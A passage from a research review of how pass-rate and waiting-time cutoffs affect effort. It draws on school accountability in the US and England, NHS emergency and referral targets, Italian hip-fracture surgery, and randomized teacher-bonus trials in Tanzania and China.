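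If the same thing happened in Chicago, part of the gain in the middle may have come from students getting better at taking the test. Neal and Schanzenbach leave the question open. Coaching may also help explain why Dee and Jacob found gains at both ends, since teachers had no reason to coach anyone for the national test Dee and Jacob used.

In Houston, the weaker students' Stanford scores in mathematics rose, so their losses on the state mathematics test don't show that they learned less mathematics. The clearer sign of harm is in reading, where Stanford scores fell for both strong and weak students. Jennings and Sohn attribute part of this decline to schools moving teaching time from reading to mathematics, where the target was harder to reach. The harm depended on which subject a school neglected and had little to do with a student's distance from the cutoff.

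The study covers only one district and two groups of students, so another local change between the two years could explain some of the results. Its findings also do not rule out that triage was worse in some schools than in others. Jennings and Sohn found suggestive evidence that coaching for the test was most pronounced in the lowest-performing schools.

### A year without scores in Florida

A cutoff can also change how teachers see individual students, whether or not the school needs their passes. Figlio's *Bright Lines, Big Effects* describes how a problem with a new state exam left Florida schools without their students' scores for a year. The scores were still valid, and researchers who saw them later could compare students with the same scores in years when schools knew the results and in the year when they did not.

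The missing information had very similar effects on students who would have been just above the cutoff and those just below it. Figlio also reports that when educators can see who is proficient, they pay much less attention to other important information about how students are doing. They seem to rely on which side of the cutoff a student is on instead of their own judgment.

This complicates the economic model. Students one point above and one point below the passing line have almost the same chance of passing next year. A school that reasoned as the model assumes would treat them almost alike, but one that relied on the pass-fail label might not.

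### College and earnings in Texas

Higher test scores matter most if they lead to better outcomes later. In Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, Deming and colleagues examine how Texas high-school students fared years after their schools came under pressure from a rating system the state introduced in 1993. The ratings depended largely on pass rates. Schools could face pressure because they risked the lowest rating, "Low-Performing," or because they were close to earning a better one, "Recognized."

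In schools at risk of the lowest rating, students who had started with low scores did better on the tenth-grade mathematics exam. They were later more likely to attend and graduate from a four-year college, and they earned more at age 25. So these schools did more to improve their pass rates than coach students for one exam.

In schools trying to reach the better rating, low-scoring students were less likely to complete college and earned less at age 25. These schools appear to have responded mainly by classifying more low-scoring students as eligible for special education, which kept those students' scores out of the rating.

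This is the strongest evidence here that judging schools on pass counts can leave students far below the passing mark worse off, because it covers their adult lives and compares them with similar students whose schools were under less pressure. But the harm seems to have come from removing students from the count, as teachers tried to do in the elementary school that Booher-Jennings observed. Keeping the weakest students in the count but giving them less tutoring might have harmed them less.

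The results also fit the fact that some schools must help weak students in order to reach their target, while others can reach it without doing so. A school at risk of the lowest rating has many failing students and needs some of them to pass. A school just short of a good rating has fewer, so it can sometimes reach that rating by removing a handful from the count.

### Since the pass counts lost their force

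From 2012, the federal government let many states replace parts of No Child Left Behind with their own systems. Kentucky combined students from several disadvantaged groups into one large group and required the schools where that group did worst to plan improvements. *The Effects of School Reform Under NCLB Waivers* (Bonilla and Dee, 2020) compared schools just on either side of the cutoff for this requirement. The reforms raised the share of proficient students by 17 percent in mathematics and 9 percent in reading.

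Bonilla and Dee suggest that combining the groups may have encouraged schools to improve teaching for everyone, because no single small group could decide the result. But their main outcome is a pass rate, which would have risen just as much if the schools had helped only borderline students. It is therefore weak evidence about students further from the passing score.

Many states also began to give schools credit for students' growth. Jennings told Kurtz that this might not end triage, because teachers may still believe that some students offer a better "return on investment" than others. She thinks research is needed to find out which students they would favor.

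American scores have since fallen, and the weakest students have lost the most. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The pandemic is not the only reason US students are losing ground* (2025) reports an analysis in which low scorers from middle- and higher-income families lost more ground than low scorers from poor families, and those without a disability lost more than those with one. The article gives the end of No Child Left Behind as one possible reason for the decline.

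The Harvard economist Tom Kane takes a similar view of the overall decline. In *New Education Scorecard Finds U-Shaped Recovery*, published by the Harvard Graduate School of Education in May 2026, he says it began about a decade ago, when policymakers ended test-based accountability and social media "took over children's lives."

The weakest students' scores fell once the pressure to raise pass counts eased, which is some evidence that the law had helped them on balance. The evidence is weak, because phones and social media spread in the same years and may have affected struggling students most. The timing also can't show whether the weakest students would have done even better under a measure that rewarded every point they gained.

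England made a sharper change in 2016, when it stopped judging secondary schools mainly by how many students got five good grades. The new main measure, Progress 8, compares each student's grates across eight subjects with those of students who had similar results at age 11. Moving a student from an E to a D now helps a school about as much as moving one from a D to a C, so schools should have much less reason to focus on the D-to-C conversion that Gillborn and Youdell described. They still have some reason to favor borderline students, because they are judged partly on how many students pass English and mathematics.

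A comparison like the one in Chicago could test this by matching students on their results at age 11 and seeing who gained after the change. But from 2017 England also introduced harder exams and a new grading scale, so it would be difficult to tell whether a shift in grades at the old C/D boundary came from Progress 8 or from the exam changes.

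## What hospital waiting-time records show around the cutoff

There are no systematic records of emergency waits from before the four-hour target, so researchers have to look for its effects in the length of later visits.

Gruber and colleagues studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The average visit lasted 155 minutes. They report on VoxEU that more than a tenth of all patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, a spike that does not appear in records from a large American hospital. Without a target, the number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval should fall gradually after the first few hours.

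False records could explain some of this. Accurately recorded times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and judged by this test, staff had miscoded fewer than 1 percent of visits. Almost a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, which is hard to explain if the times were easy to alter. But the digit test would probably not detect nurses scanning patients out while they were still waiting for a bed, a practice that staff in New Zealand described.

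### From a spike to minutes saved

Bunching estimation uses the spike to estimate how much time patients saved. Gruber and colleagues counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval and excluded the range around four hours where the target probably changed waits. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts on either side and extended it across the gap to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval without the target.

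The table gives a made-up example with wider intervals.

| Time in the department | Patients expected from the curve | Patients recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 to 3:30 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3:30 to 4:00 | 80 | 150 | +70 |
| 4:00 to 4:30 | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| 4:30 to 5:00 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 5:00 to 5:30 | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The 70 extra patients who left before four hours match the 70 missing afterward. If everyone left at the midpoint of their time interval, the missing patients would have stayed 272 minutes on average and the extra ones stayed 225, or about 47 minutes less per patient. That comes to about 3,300 minutes in total, or 11 minutes for each of the 300 patients in the table.

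In the real data, the gap ran from 180 to 400 minutes. Gruber and colleagues chose the start by eye, where the counts began to change sharply. They set the end so that the number of extra patients before four hours equaled the number missing after it. Patients who moved across the four-hour limit saved 59 minutes on average. The average saving was 21 minutes, or 8 percent, for everyone in the gap and 7 minutes for all patients. These figures imply that about one patient in eight moved. In the 2018 draft, the 21-minute figure was 19.

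The method assumes that the target didn't change how many people came to the emergency department and had no effect on waits outside the gap. The estimate is too high if staff kept patients with simple problems waiting so they could deal with those near the limit, and too low if they hurried everyone because they couldn't tell who would be late.

Gruber and colleagues got similar results when they started the gap at 160 or 200 minutes. They also checked whether new arrivals waited longer when other patients in the department were close to four hours. New patients expected to leave within three hours had no particular delay. Those likely to stay between three and four hours waited longer, and the delay was largest for those likely to stay longest. So doctors took time from some patients to help others beat the limit, but the patients who lost time would soon be close to the limit themselves.

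The estimate compares hospitals as they were with the same hospitals if the four-hour mark had stopped mattering but they had kept their staff and computer systems. Hospitals had added some of those staff and systems because of the target, so the target's full effect since 2004 could be larger.

### More admissions and fewer deaths

Patients who left just before four hours were more likely to be admitted to a ward than those who left just after. This alone doesn't show that the target changed doctors' decisions. Patients with longer stays tend to be sicker, so getting some of them out before the limit raises the admission rate just before it.

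Suppose that without a target, hospitals would admit 36 percent of patients who leave in the fourth hour and 54 percent of those who leave later. If the target causes some of the later patients to leave in the fourth hour instead, and they make up a third of that group, its admission rate rises to 42 percent without any doctor changing a decision. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect. If the recorded rate is 46 percent, the remaining four points are the distortion effect, in which doctors admit patients they would not otherwise have admitted.

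To separate the two in the real data, they fitted curves to admission rates, costs and deaths at each length of stay. This also assumes that the patients whom staff moved forward were similar to those who still missed the limit. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they arrived by ambulance. The patients moved forward had slightly more previous illness, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was. Staff also had little opportunity to choose among patients, because in a typical hour a hospital had three or four patients approaching the limit and about as many doctors on shift, whereas a Texas teacher had a whole class to choose from.

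After this adjustment, the target raised the admission rate by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 percent. Without the target, about three-quarters of the additional patients admitted would have gone home. Doctors also ordered about 5 percent more tests, such as X-rays and blood tests, but gave no more treatments in the emergency department. The extra admissions didn't significantly increase time on the wards or the number of procedures, so Gruber and colleagues think many were placeholders to stop the waiting-time clock. The government still pays hospitals for each admission, and costs over 30 days rose by about 5 percent.

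Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent, and the reduction was still 3 percent after a year. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 17,800 patients in 2012–13 survived for at least 30 days because of the target. If the benefit lasted only a year, each additional year of life cost about $43,000. They consider this low by American standards and near the top of the range British authorities accept. The version published in 2023 reports the same 21-minute and 14 percent estimates.

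### Did shorter waits save the lives?

The target shortened waits and increased admissions, and either could have saved lives. To find out which did, Gruber and colleagues looked for groups of patients in which one changed much more than the other.

The researchers first compared 36 groups of diagnoses. The target shortened waits more for patients with more dangerous conditions, and their mortality fell the most, but their admission rate didn't rise by more than other patients' did. The researchers then compared days when the wards were crowded with days when they had space. Crowding limited the additional admissions but hardly affected the time saved, and deaths fell by about the same amount. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits reduced deaths, rather than the additional admissions.

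The first comparison is weaker than it looks, because seriously ill patients have the most to gain from almost any improvement in care. The second is better evidence that admissions were not the cause, but it can't rule out other changes, such as the additional tests.

The causes of death are also consistent with faster treatment saving lives. About 70 percent of the reduction came from circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which are more dangerous when treatment is late. Deaths from cancer, which an hour's delay in an emergency department should rarely affect, didn't change significantly. Nearly half of the time saved came before treatment began and nearly half during treatment in the department, so patients who needed a specialist on a ward also reached one sooner. Gruber and colleagues call the evidence highly suggestive but don't claim it is proof.

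Their method has another weakness. To estimate how many patients would have died without the target, it uses deaths among those who stayed longer than about four hours and twenty minutes, assuming that the target didn't affect them. If staff neglected these patients and more of them died, the estimate would be too high, and the method would count some of that harm as lives saved among patients who left in time.

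Even so, the study is a strong reason not to treat bunching as a sign of harm. The spike includes patients who got faster care and probably lived longer because of it, along with patients whose admission achieved little. Gruber and colleagues suggest that, without pressure, doctors either didn't know how much delay mattered or didn't give it enough weight. A target that counters this mistake can do good even if the pressure it creates is uneven. But the study compares a cutoff with no pressure at all, so it can't show whether a penalty for every minute of waiting would have saved more lives.

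### Hospital trusts that exactly meet their target

The four-hour records show what staff did for individual patients. To see how hospitals respond to the percentage they must reach, researchers have studied how NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals, performed on other waiting-time standards.

*Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England* (Quinn, Bird and colleagues, 2023) covers planned treatment at up to 139 trusts a year between January 2016 and September 2021. Under the standard, at least 92 percent of the patients still on a trust's waiting list at the end of each month should have been waiting for less than 18 weeks.

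They used a density test, which checks whether results just above a cutoff are suspiciously common compared with those just below it. The test fits one smooth curve to the number of results below 92 percent and another to the number above, then compares their heights at 92. If trusts paid no attention to the cutoff, the curves should nearly meet, since a trust is about as likely to reach 92.1 percent as 91.9. The test sets the width of the band of results used on each side, so the researcher can't pick a width that produces the desired answer.

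In every financial year from 2015–16 to 2019–20, the curves were much too far apart to be plausibly explained by chance. There were fewer results just below 92 percent, a cluster at 92, and then a quick drop above it. The dip below the cutoff suggests that some trusts worked to reach it. Others may have eased off once they were safe, which would also add to the cluster.

Fines can't fully explain the spike. Trusts that missed the standard could at first lose up to 2.5 percent of their income, but the spike was only slightly smaller after the NHS removed this penalty in 2017–18. Trusts still faced closer supervision from regulators and unfavorable comparisons with other trusts.

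The spike disappeared in 2020–21 and 2021–22, when the pandemic left nearly all trusts unable to meet the standard. The median trust had 92 percent of its waiting patients under 18 weeks in 2015–16 but only 64 percent in 2020–21. The economic model predicts that the spike will disappear when institutions are far from their own target. However, so few trusts were near 92 percent that the test had to use results up to seven points away, compared with about one and a half points before. It therefore provides little evidence about whether trusts that were still close had stopped trying.

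Quinn and colleagues suggest that trusts may have chosen patients according to the target instead of medical need. The Sidmouth Herald reported that the NHS denied this. The spike doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it shows how many trusts reached 92 percent but not which patients they treated to get there.

They also write that the standard gives no encouragement to treat patients who have already waited more than 18 weeks, but it does encourage a trust to treat them until the trust reaches 92 percent. Suppose a trust has 1,000 patients on its list and 85 have passed 18 weeks, so its figure is 91.5 percent. Treating any six of the 85, whether they have waited 19 weeks or 40, takes them off the list and raises the figure to just over 92 percent. Treating six patients who joined the list a month ago would instead lower the figure slightly.

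Unlike the four-hour target, the 18-week standard counts people who are still waiting. An emergency patient who passes four hours counts as late whatever happens next, but a patient who passes 18 weeks keeps counting against the trust until treatment starts. How an authority counts cases can therefore determine whether those past the cutoff still receive effort.

The NHS as a whole has remained far from meeting the 18-week standard. In December 2024, 7.5 million patients were waiting, and more than two-fifths of them had waited longer than 18 weeks, according to *Referral to treatment times in the National Health Service of England*.

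### One cancer standard stands out

Not every target has a spike. In *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* (Quinn, Bird and Lilford, 2024), the same density test gave very different results for three cancer standards between 2010–11 and 2022–23.

| Standard | Required share of patients | Fine per late patient, 2013–14 to 2020–21 | Median result, 2010–11 | Median result, 2022–23 | Years with statistical evidence of a spike |
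|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a specialist within 2 weeks of urgent referral | 93% | £200 | 96% | 85% | 3 of 13 |
| Start treatment within 31 days of the decision to treat | 96% | £1,000 | 99% | 95% | 3 of 13 |
| Start treatment within 62 days of referral | 85% | £1,000 | 88% | 64% | 13 of 13 |

The pattern probably reflects how close trusts were to the required share. The size of the fine can't explain it, because the fine was the same for the 31-day and 62-day standards. For most of the period, the median trust treated 98 or 99 percent of patients within 31 days, so it was under little pressure. The median for the 62-day standard stayed between 85 and 88 percent until 2017–18, which put many trusts right at the required share.

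Quinn and colleagues add that the 62-day standard covers the whole route from referral to treatment, so a trust has more chances to speed up care for a patient who is behind schedule. It also applies to fewer patients than the two-week standard, so each patient has more effect on the percentage.

But distance from the cutoff doesn't explain why the 62-day spike persisted through the pandemic, when most trusts were far below 85 percent. Small patient numbers may contribute. A trust that treats 20 patients in a month can score exactly 85 percent by treating 17 of them on time, but it can't score 84 or 86. Small trusts would therefore score exactly 85 percent fairly often without aiming for it.

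Late cancer patients may also be worse off than late patients on the 18-week list, because the 62-day figure counts people when they start treatment. If a trust has treated 100 patients this month, 85 of them on time, treating one more late patient lowers its figure to 84.2 percent. The trust could keep the figure at 85 percent by postponing that patient until next month. The study has no information on individual patients, so it can't show whether any trust did this.

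In August 2023, the government announced it would keep the 31-day and 62-day standards and replace the two-week standard with one for diagnosis within 28 days. Quinn and colleagues object that there was no clear evidence of benefit, and call for randomized trials of targets and of different ways to design them.

### After four hours

Gruber and colleagues can't tell whether emergency patients wait longer after they pass the limit, because their method assumes that the target doesn't affect stays of more than 400 minutes. They found that the admission rate stayed raised for about 20 minutes after the limit, which they attribute to patients whom staff had tried to get out in time but who narrowly missed the limit.

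More recent figures allow a rough check. In November 2025, major emergency departments dealt with 60.3 percent of patients within four hours, up 3.3 percentage points from a year earlier, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Worryingly high 'trolley waits' indicate deep-rooted problems, despite fractional performance improvements*. Waits of more than twelve hours from arrival fell by only 3,200, from 150,696.

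These numbers and RCEM's attendance figures together imply that stays of more than four hours fell by about 6 percent and stays of more than twelve hours by about 2 percent. Among patients who stayed more than four hours, the share who stayed more than twelve rose from 24.5 to 25.6 percent.

This would happen if hospitals had concentrated on patients who had waited close to four hours, or if they had found quicker ways to treat minor injuries while patients who needed a bed waited as long as before. Two months of totals can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither explanation would show that anyone past the limit waited longer because of the target.

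The longest waits have since become more common. *'It's a political failure'* (RCEM, 2025) reports that 164,880 patients, or one in nine, spent twelve hours or more in a major emergency department in October 2025. A year later the number was over 170,000, according to *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (Church, 2026). Between those dates, *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (NHS England, 2026) reported a record number of patients seen within four hours. Both numbers can rise when more people come to emergency departments, so these figures don't prove that hospitals saw more patients within four hours at the expense of those who waited longest.

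Among patients admitted to English hospitals, deaths within 30 days become more common after waits of about five hours and keep rising with longer waits. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine links more than 16,600 deaths in a year to long waits. These deaths would be evidence against the four-hour target only if the target had made waits longer, and these figures don't show that it did.

A better test might come from 14 trusts that tried other standards between May 2019 and June 2023. NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2026* (2026) notes that during this time they reported their attendances but not how many patients stayed more than four hours. Researchers with access to individual records could check whether the spike at four hours shrank in these trusts and whether late patients left sooner. The pandemic began less than a year into the trial, though, so they would need to compare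 the 14 trusts with similar trusts outside it.

### The targets hospitals now face

Most hospitals are now too far below the 95 percent standard for it to matter much as a cutoff. Only 4 percent of hospital sites met the four-hour target in October 2025, according to the King's Fund's *Latest performance data shows NHS heading into a winter blizzard*. The interim aim for March 2026 was 78 percent, and the NHS as a whole reached 73.8 percent in December 2025, up from 71.1 percent a year earlier, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026). These national figures are higher than RCEM's because they include smaller units that treat minor problems. Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026) lists an objective of 82 percent in the planning framework for 2026–27 to 2028–29. The government is unlikely to achieve any of its goals for the NHS, according to the Institute for Government's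 *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026).

A target within easier reach gives more hospitals a reason to try, but it still counts patients by the same four-hour limit. The new twelve-hour target changes which patients affect the figure. In October 2025, one in nine patients at major departments waited that long, so many hospitals are probably close to the permitted one in ten. If hospitals respond as they did to the four-hour limit, patients who have waited ten or eleven hours should gain the most, while treating those who have already waited thirteen hours sooner will again have no effect on the figure. NHS England's *ECDS Supplementary Analysis Statistical Commentary January 2026* (2026) still describes its twelve-hour data as an official statistic "in development," so it may be some time before anyone can confidently look for a spike at twelve hours.

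### Hip fractures in northern Italy

In at least one case, waits far beyond a time limit became shorter after the limit was introduced. In 2011, the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna began judging the heads of its public hospitals partly by how many hip-fracture patients had surgery within two days of admission. In *The quicker the better*, Lippi Bruni and Verzulli compared 50,573 hip-fracture patients between 2007 and 2016 with 8,976 patients who had surgery for a broken lower leg, which the policy didn't cover. Waits for the two groups had followed similar trends before 2011.

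| | Hip, 2007–2010 | Hip, 2011–2016 | Lower leg, 2007–2010 | Lower leg, 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery within 2 days | 47% | 70% | 43% | 50% |
| Surgery after 4 days or more | 34% | 16% | 40% | 33% |
| Average wait | 3.3 days | 2.3 days | 3.6 days | 3.1 days |

By 2016, waits for hip surgery had fallen by about 23 percent relative to waits for lower-leg surgery. Lippi Bruni and Verzulli conclude that the policy shifted the whole distribution of waits, not just those near the two-day limit. They got similar results using emergency gallbladder operations as the comparison.

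The table shows no sign that hospitals abandoned patients once the two days were up. Among hip patients who missed the two-day limit, the share waiting four days or more fell from 63 percent before the policy to 52 percent afterward. Among lower-leg patients who missed it, the share fell only from 70 to 66 percent. The overall drop in four-day waits isn't enough to show this, because hospitals could have achieved it by moving some patients from four days to two while leaving the rest where they were. Hospitals may still have brought forward the patients who would otherwise have waited longest.

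There is also no sign that the improvement harmed other patients, since waits for lower-leg surgery fell too. It is less clear whether hip patients became healthier. Their hospital stays after surgery didn't get significantly shorter, and the study didn't measure deaths.

The incentive differed from the English one in ways that may have mattered. The managers' score rose in steps, with 5 points out of 10 for getting more than 50 percent of patients into surgery on time, 8 points for more than 70 percent, 9 for more than 80 and 10 for more than 90. A hospital that had passed one step could therefore gain points by reaching the next, and lose them by slipping back. The money involved was small, because hip surgery was one item on a list that determined half of a bonus worth at most a fifth of a manager's pay. The region also audited hospitals and gave managers regular data on their waits, so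 the bonus may not explain all of the improvement.

The kind of delay may also matter, because an emergency department can end a patient's recorded wait by moving them to a ward, while a hip patient's wait ends only with an operation. A hospital that adds operating time to get more patients treated within two days also shortens the queue for everyone behind them.

Nigel Edwards, then head of the Nuffield Trust, drew a similar distinction when he commented on the English 18-week study (Medical Xpress, *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target*, 2023). He thought the most sustainable way to meet a target was to redesign the work so that good results follow from it. Hospitals that lack the money or skills to do this are more likely to overwork their staff or game the figures.

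## Randomized trials of teacher pay with and without cutoffs

A randomized trial in Tanzania comes closest to comparing teacher pay schemes with and without cutoffs. It found no clear sign that teachers paid through cutoffs neglected the weakest or strongest students. But the cutoff scheme had several cutoffs per subject, so the trial doesn't show what a single cutoff would have done.

### Two ways to pay teachers in Tanzania

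Mbiti and colleagues ran their trial in 2015 and 2016 in a nationally representative sample of 180 public primary schools. In 60 schools, teachers of the first three grades earned a bonus for each skill their students mastered. Another 60 used pay for percentile, Barlevy and Neal's system of contests between similar students. The remaining 60 offered no bonus. Both schemes had a budget of about $3 per student a year, and the average bonus was roughly half a month's pay. Teachers in all 180 schools received reports on their students' starting levels, so they had some idea of who was far behind.

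In the cutoff scheme, each skill had a fixed pot of money, which teachers shared according to how many of their students passed. Suppose addition and multiplication each have a pot of $1,000. If 250 students pass addition and 100 pass multiplication, each pass is worth $4 in addition and $10 in multiplication. In the first year, a third grader earned the teacher $0.33 for passing addition and another $1.74 for passing multiplication. A teacher could hardly affect these amounts, since the average school had only 1.6 percent of the students in the scheme.

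Paying more for harder skills draws teachers' effort toward them. Suppose 80 percent of students pass one skill and 20 percent pass another. A little extra teaching raises a typical student's chance of passing by the same amount in both, because p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, is 0.16 for each. But a pass in the harder skill pays four times as much, so teaching it is worth four times as much to the teacher. Even at that rate, teaching the harder skill to a student with a 0.1 percent chance of passing it is worth only about a fortieth as much as teaching the easier skill to a typical student. Teachers therefore have little reason to spend effort on such a student unless the scheme also pays for something easier.

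For percentile pay, the researchers grouped students in each grade and subject by their scores from the year before. At the end of the year, they ranked the students within each group. In the first year, a student in the top 1 percent of a group earned the teacher $1.77 in each subject, a student in the middle earned $0.89, and one at the bottom earned nothing. A weak student who overtook most other weak students therefore earned the teacher more than a strong student who fell behind other strong ones. Students who missed the test ranked last, so teachers had no reason to keep weak students at home.

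First graders had no earlier scores, so the researchers grouped them by their school's past average instead. This made the contests less fair, because a strong first grader could compete against a weak one.

### Scores after two years

Students took two kinds of test. One determined the bonuses, and the other, given to a sample of students, was only for research. Students in the control schools took both, so the researchers could measure gains on each. The table shows the combined gains in math and Kiswahili, the language of instruction, in standard deviations.

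| Test and year | Several cutoffs | Percentile pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus test, first year | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Bonus test, second year | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Research test, first year | 0.057 | −0.027 |
| Research test, second year | 0.095 | 0.041 |

On the research test, only the second-year gain under the cutoff scheme was statistically significant. Mbiti and colleagues think the gains were larger on the bonus test because teachers had a reason to make students take it seriously. Students in the bonus schools were also more likely to show up for the bonus test. In the second year, attendance at the test was 5 percentage points higher under the cutoff scheme than in the control schools, where it was 83 percent. The true gains could be noticeably larger or smaller, depending on who the extra students were.

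The cutoff scheme's lead over percentile pay is uncertain too. On the bonus test in the second year, the lead was 0.096 standard deviations, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the schemes were equally effective. Without the first graders, whose contests were poorly matched, the two schemes raised scores on the research test by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.11 standard deviations. The safest conclusion is that percentile pay showed no advantage, although in theory it should do better.

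Mbiti and colleagues then divided students into fifths by their starting scores. In the second year, neither scheme's effects differed clearly between the fifths on either test. Scores within each class also became more equal under both schemes, which would be surprising if teachers had neglected their weakest students.

The second-year pass rates for math skills show similar breadth. The last two columns give the increase over the control schools in percentage points.

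| Skill | Passed in control schools | Several cutoffs | Percentile pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 94% | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Comparing numbers | 79% | +2.7 | +3.9 |
| Recognizing numbers | 68% | +4.1 | +6.0 |
| Addition | 60% | +4.4 | +3.9 |
| Subtraction | 56% | +4.6 | +2.6 |
| Division | 18% | +4.0 | +2.2 |
| Multiplication | 11% | +5.1 | +2.5 |

Under the cutoff scheme, the largest increase was in multiplication, which few students could do and for which teachers had earned the most per pass in the first year. Percentile pay seems to have helped more with the easier skills. This pattern fits teachers responding to the amounts paid per pass, but none of the differences between the two schemes in this table is large enough to rule out chance.

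Neither scheme seems to have lowered scores in subjects or grades without a bonus. Compared with the control schools, science scores were slightly but not significantly higher, and fourth graders did no worse.

### Why there was no sign of triage

The appendix to the Tanzanian study gives some reason to doubt the obvious explanation, that several cutoffs put more students within reach of one. It models a teacher with 17 students whose starting levels are evenly spread over a wide range. Each extra bit of effort for a student is harder for the teacher than the last, and the bonus budget is the same under every scheme. With percentile pay, the teacher gives every student the same effort, for a total of 3.39 units. With three cutoffs, total effort is 1.97 units, and students at either end of the range get very little. Students between two cutoffs may also get little if the cutoffs are too far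 apart. A single cutoff produces between 1.55 and 2.37 units, depending on where it is.

In Tanzania, some cutoffs were much easier to reach than others. Nearly every first grader could reach the one for counting. But in first-grade Kiswahili, almost everyone who passed even the easiest skill scored in the top half on the second-year test. If gains depended only on whether students had a cutoff they could reach, students at the bottom should have gained much less in that subject than in math. The results by starting score combine the subjects, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

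Teachers may also have found the cutoff scheme easier to act on, because a list of skills shows them what to teach, while a contest against unknown students in other schools doesn't. Teachers on percentile pay expected bonuses 18 percent lower than those in the cutoff scheme, even though the budgets were equal. In schools where most teachers were new to bonuses, percentile pay had no effect on bonus test scores in the first year (−0.03) and a small, uncertain effect in the second (0.08). The cutoff scheme raised scores in those schools by 0.12 in the first year and 0.20 in the second.

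Most teachers in each scheme could answer questions about how it worked. Where at least half of the teachers had earned bonuses before, percentile pay raised scores by 0.17 in both years, compared with 0.28 and 0.29 under the cutoff scheme. Those teachers had earned their bonuses under an earlier cutoff scheme, which may have prepared them better for the new cutoffs than for percentile pay.

Ease of use can explain why the cutoff scheme worked well on average, but it explains the even gains only if teachers responded to the list of skills by teaching the whole class better. Some evidence suggests they did. In the second year, students under the cutoff scheme were no more likely to report getting extra help outside class than students in the control schools, where 6 percent did. They were more likely to say that their teacher called them by name (about 58 percent, compared with 50 percent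 in the control schools). In the Texas elementary school, by contrast, triage consisted largely of extra help for selected children. Tutoring a few students may not have been practical in Tanzanian schools, which had about 43 students per teacher and often more in the early grades.

Another possibility is that teaching does more for students who already know more, which would lead teachers on percentile pay to favor strong students. The first-year results on the research test fit this idea. Percentile pay helped the strongest fifth significantly more than the weakest, and the cutoff scheme showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. This pattern was gone by the second year. If the even gains under percentile pay mean that teaching was about equally productive for everyone, the model predicts that students in the middle would gain the most under the cutoff scheme, but they did not.

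However, the tests could have missed a modest hump. The research test covered about 4,900 students in the second year, or at most 330 for each combination of starting fifth and payment scheme. By a rough calculation, the gains of two fifths would have had to differ by about 0.17 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance, nearly twice the scheme's average effect of 0.095. The bonus test also showed no clear differences, and because it covered almost 60,000 students, a shortage of data is a weaker objection there. But the results also combine grades and subjects with cutoffs in different places, so averaging could hide a hump around each cutoff.

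Mbiti and colleagues also looked for bunching around the cutoffs and found none. Most students scored well above or well below each cutoff, and the researchers conclude that teachers didn't target students near the cutoffs. The lack of bunching is weaker evidence here than it would be in a hospital, because a nurse can get a patient out at three hours and fifty-five minutes, but a teacher can't make a child score exactly one point above the cutoff. Even if teachers helped only borderline students, luck on test day would spread those students' scores out.

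The most plausible account is that low cutoffs gave teachers a reason to help weak students, a clear list of skills made it easier to improve lessons for everyone, and any remaining unevenness was too small or scattered to detect. The trial is good evidence that students far behind can gain when teachers' pay depends on cutoffs, but much weaker evidence that gains were equal.

### The follow-up in Tanzania

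Twaweza, the East African civil society group behind the bonuses, kept the cutoff scheme for a further phase from 2019 to 2021. RISE's *Designing and Testing a Scalable Teacher Incentive Programme in Tanzania* reports preliminary results. Scores on the research test rose by 0.16 standard deviations in the second year and 0.18 in the third, while scores on the bonus test rose by 0.37 and 0.44. The gains again did not differ systematically by starting score in any year.

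This makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke. But the phase had no percentile pay, so it compares the cutoff scheme only with no bonus. To save money, Twaweza tested a random sample of 15 students in each of the first two grades instead of everyone. Teachers couldn't know in advance which students would count, but borderline students were as likely to be sampled as any others, so sampling alone didn't discourage teachers from neglecting students far from a cutoff.

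Triage might also be difficult because teachers seem to overestimate their students and so may not know which ones are borderline. In a survey before this phase, teachers of the first three grades estimated that 70 percent of their students could read and understand a short second-grade story. When interviewers tested second and third graders, only 27 percent could. This explanation is less convincing for the 2015–16 results, because teachers then had a report on each student.

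### Three schemes without cutoffs in China

*Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in China that compared percentile pay with two simpler schemes, all without cutoffs. The trial covered sixth-grade math teachers in 216 rural primary schools. It assigned 54 schools to pay based on the class's average score, 56 to pay based on the class's average gain over the year, and 54 to percentile pay. The other 52 schools were controls.

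The researchers ranked teachers against others by one of three measures: their students' average final score, average gain, or average percentile among students with similar starting scores. If one student in a class of two rises from 40 to 50 points and beats 70 percent of the students who started at a similar level, and the other rises from 80 to 84 and beats 60 percent, the three measures are 67, 7 and 65. According to a 2015 draft by Loyalka and colleagues, each percentile a teacher rose in the ranking added 35 yuan, up to 3,500 yuan ($547), or about a month's salary. Half the bonus schools got double these amounts. Because every percentile added the same amount, teachers had no particular rank to aim for.

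Percentile pay raised math scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, with gains across the range of starting scores. Pay for average gains and pay for the class average had no significant effect on students at any level. In the 2015 draft, percentile pay clearly did better than pay for average gains, but its lead over pay for the class average was only 0.064 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The 2016 draft reports that a comparison of the full range of scores favored percentile pay over both other schemes. Doubling the bonuses made no significant difference.

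The trial also shows that teachers can favor some students even when their pay has no cutoff. Under the two simpler schemes, teachers focused on the students whose scores they thought they could raise the most. This fits the earlier point that judging a school by its average doesn't guarantee every student attention. Teachers on percentile pay didn't focus on these students.

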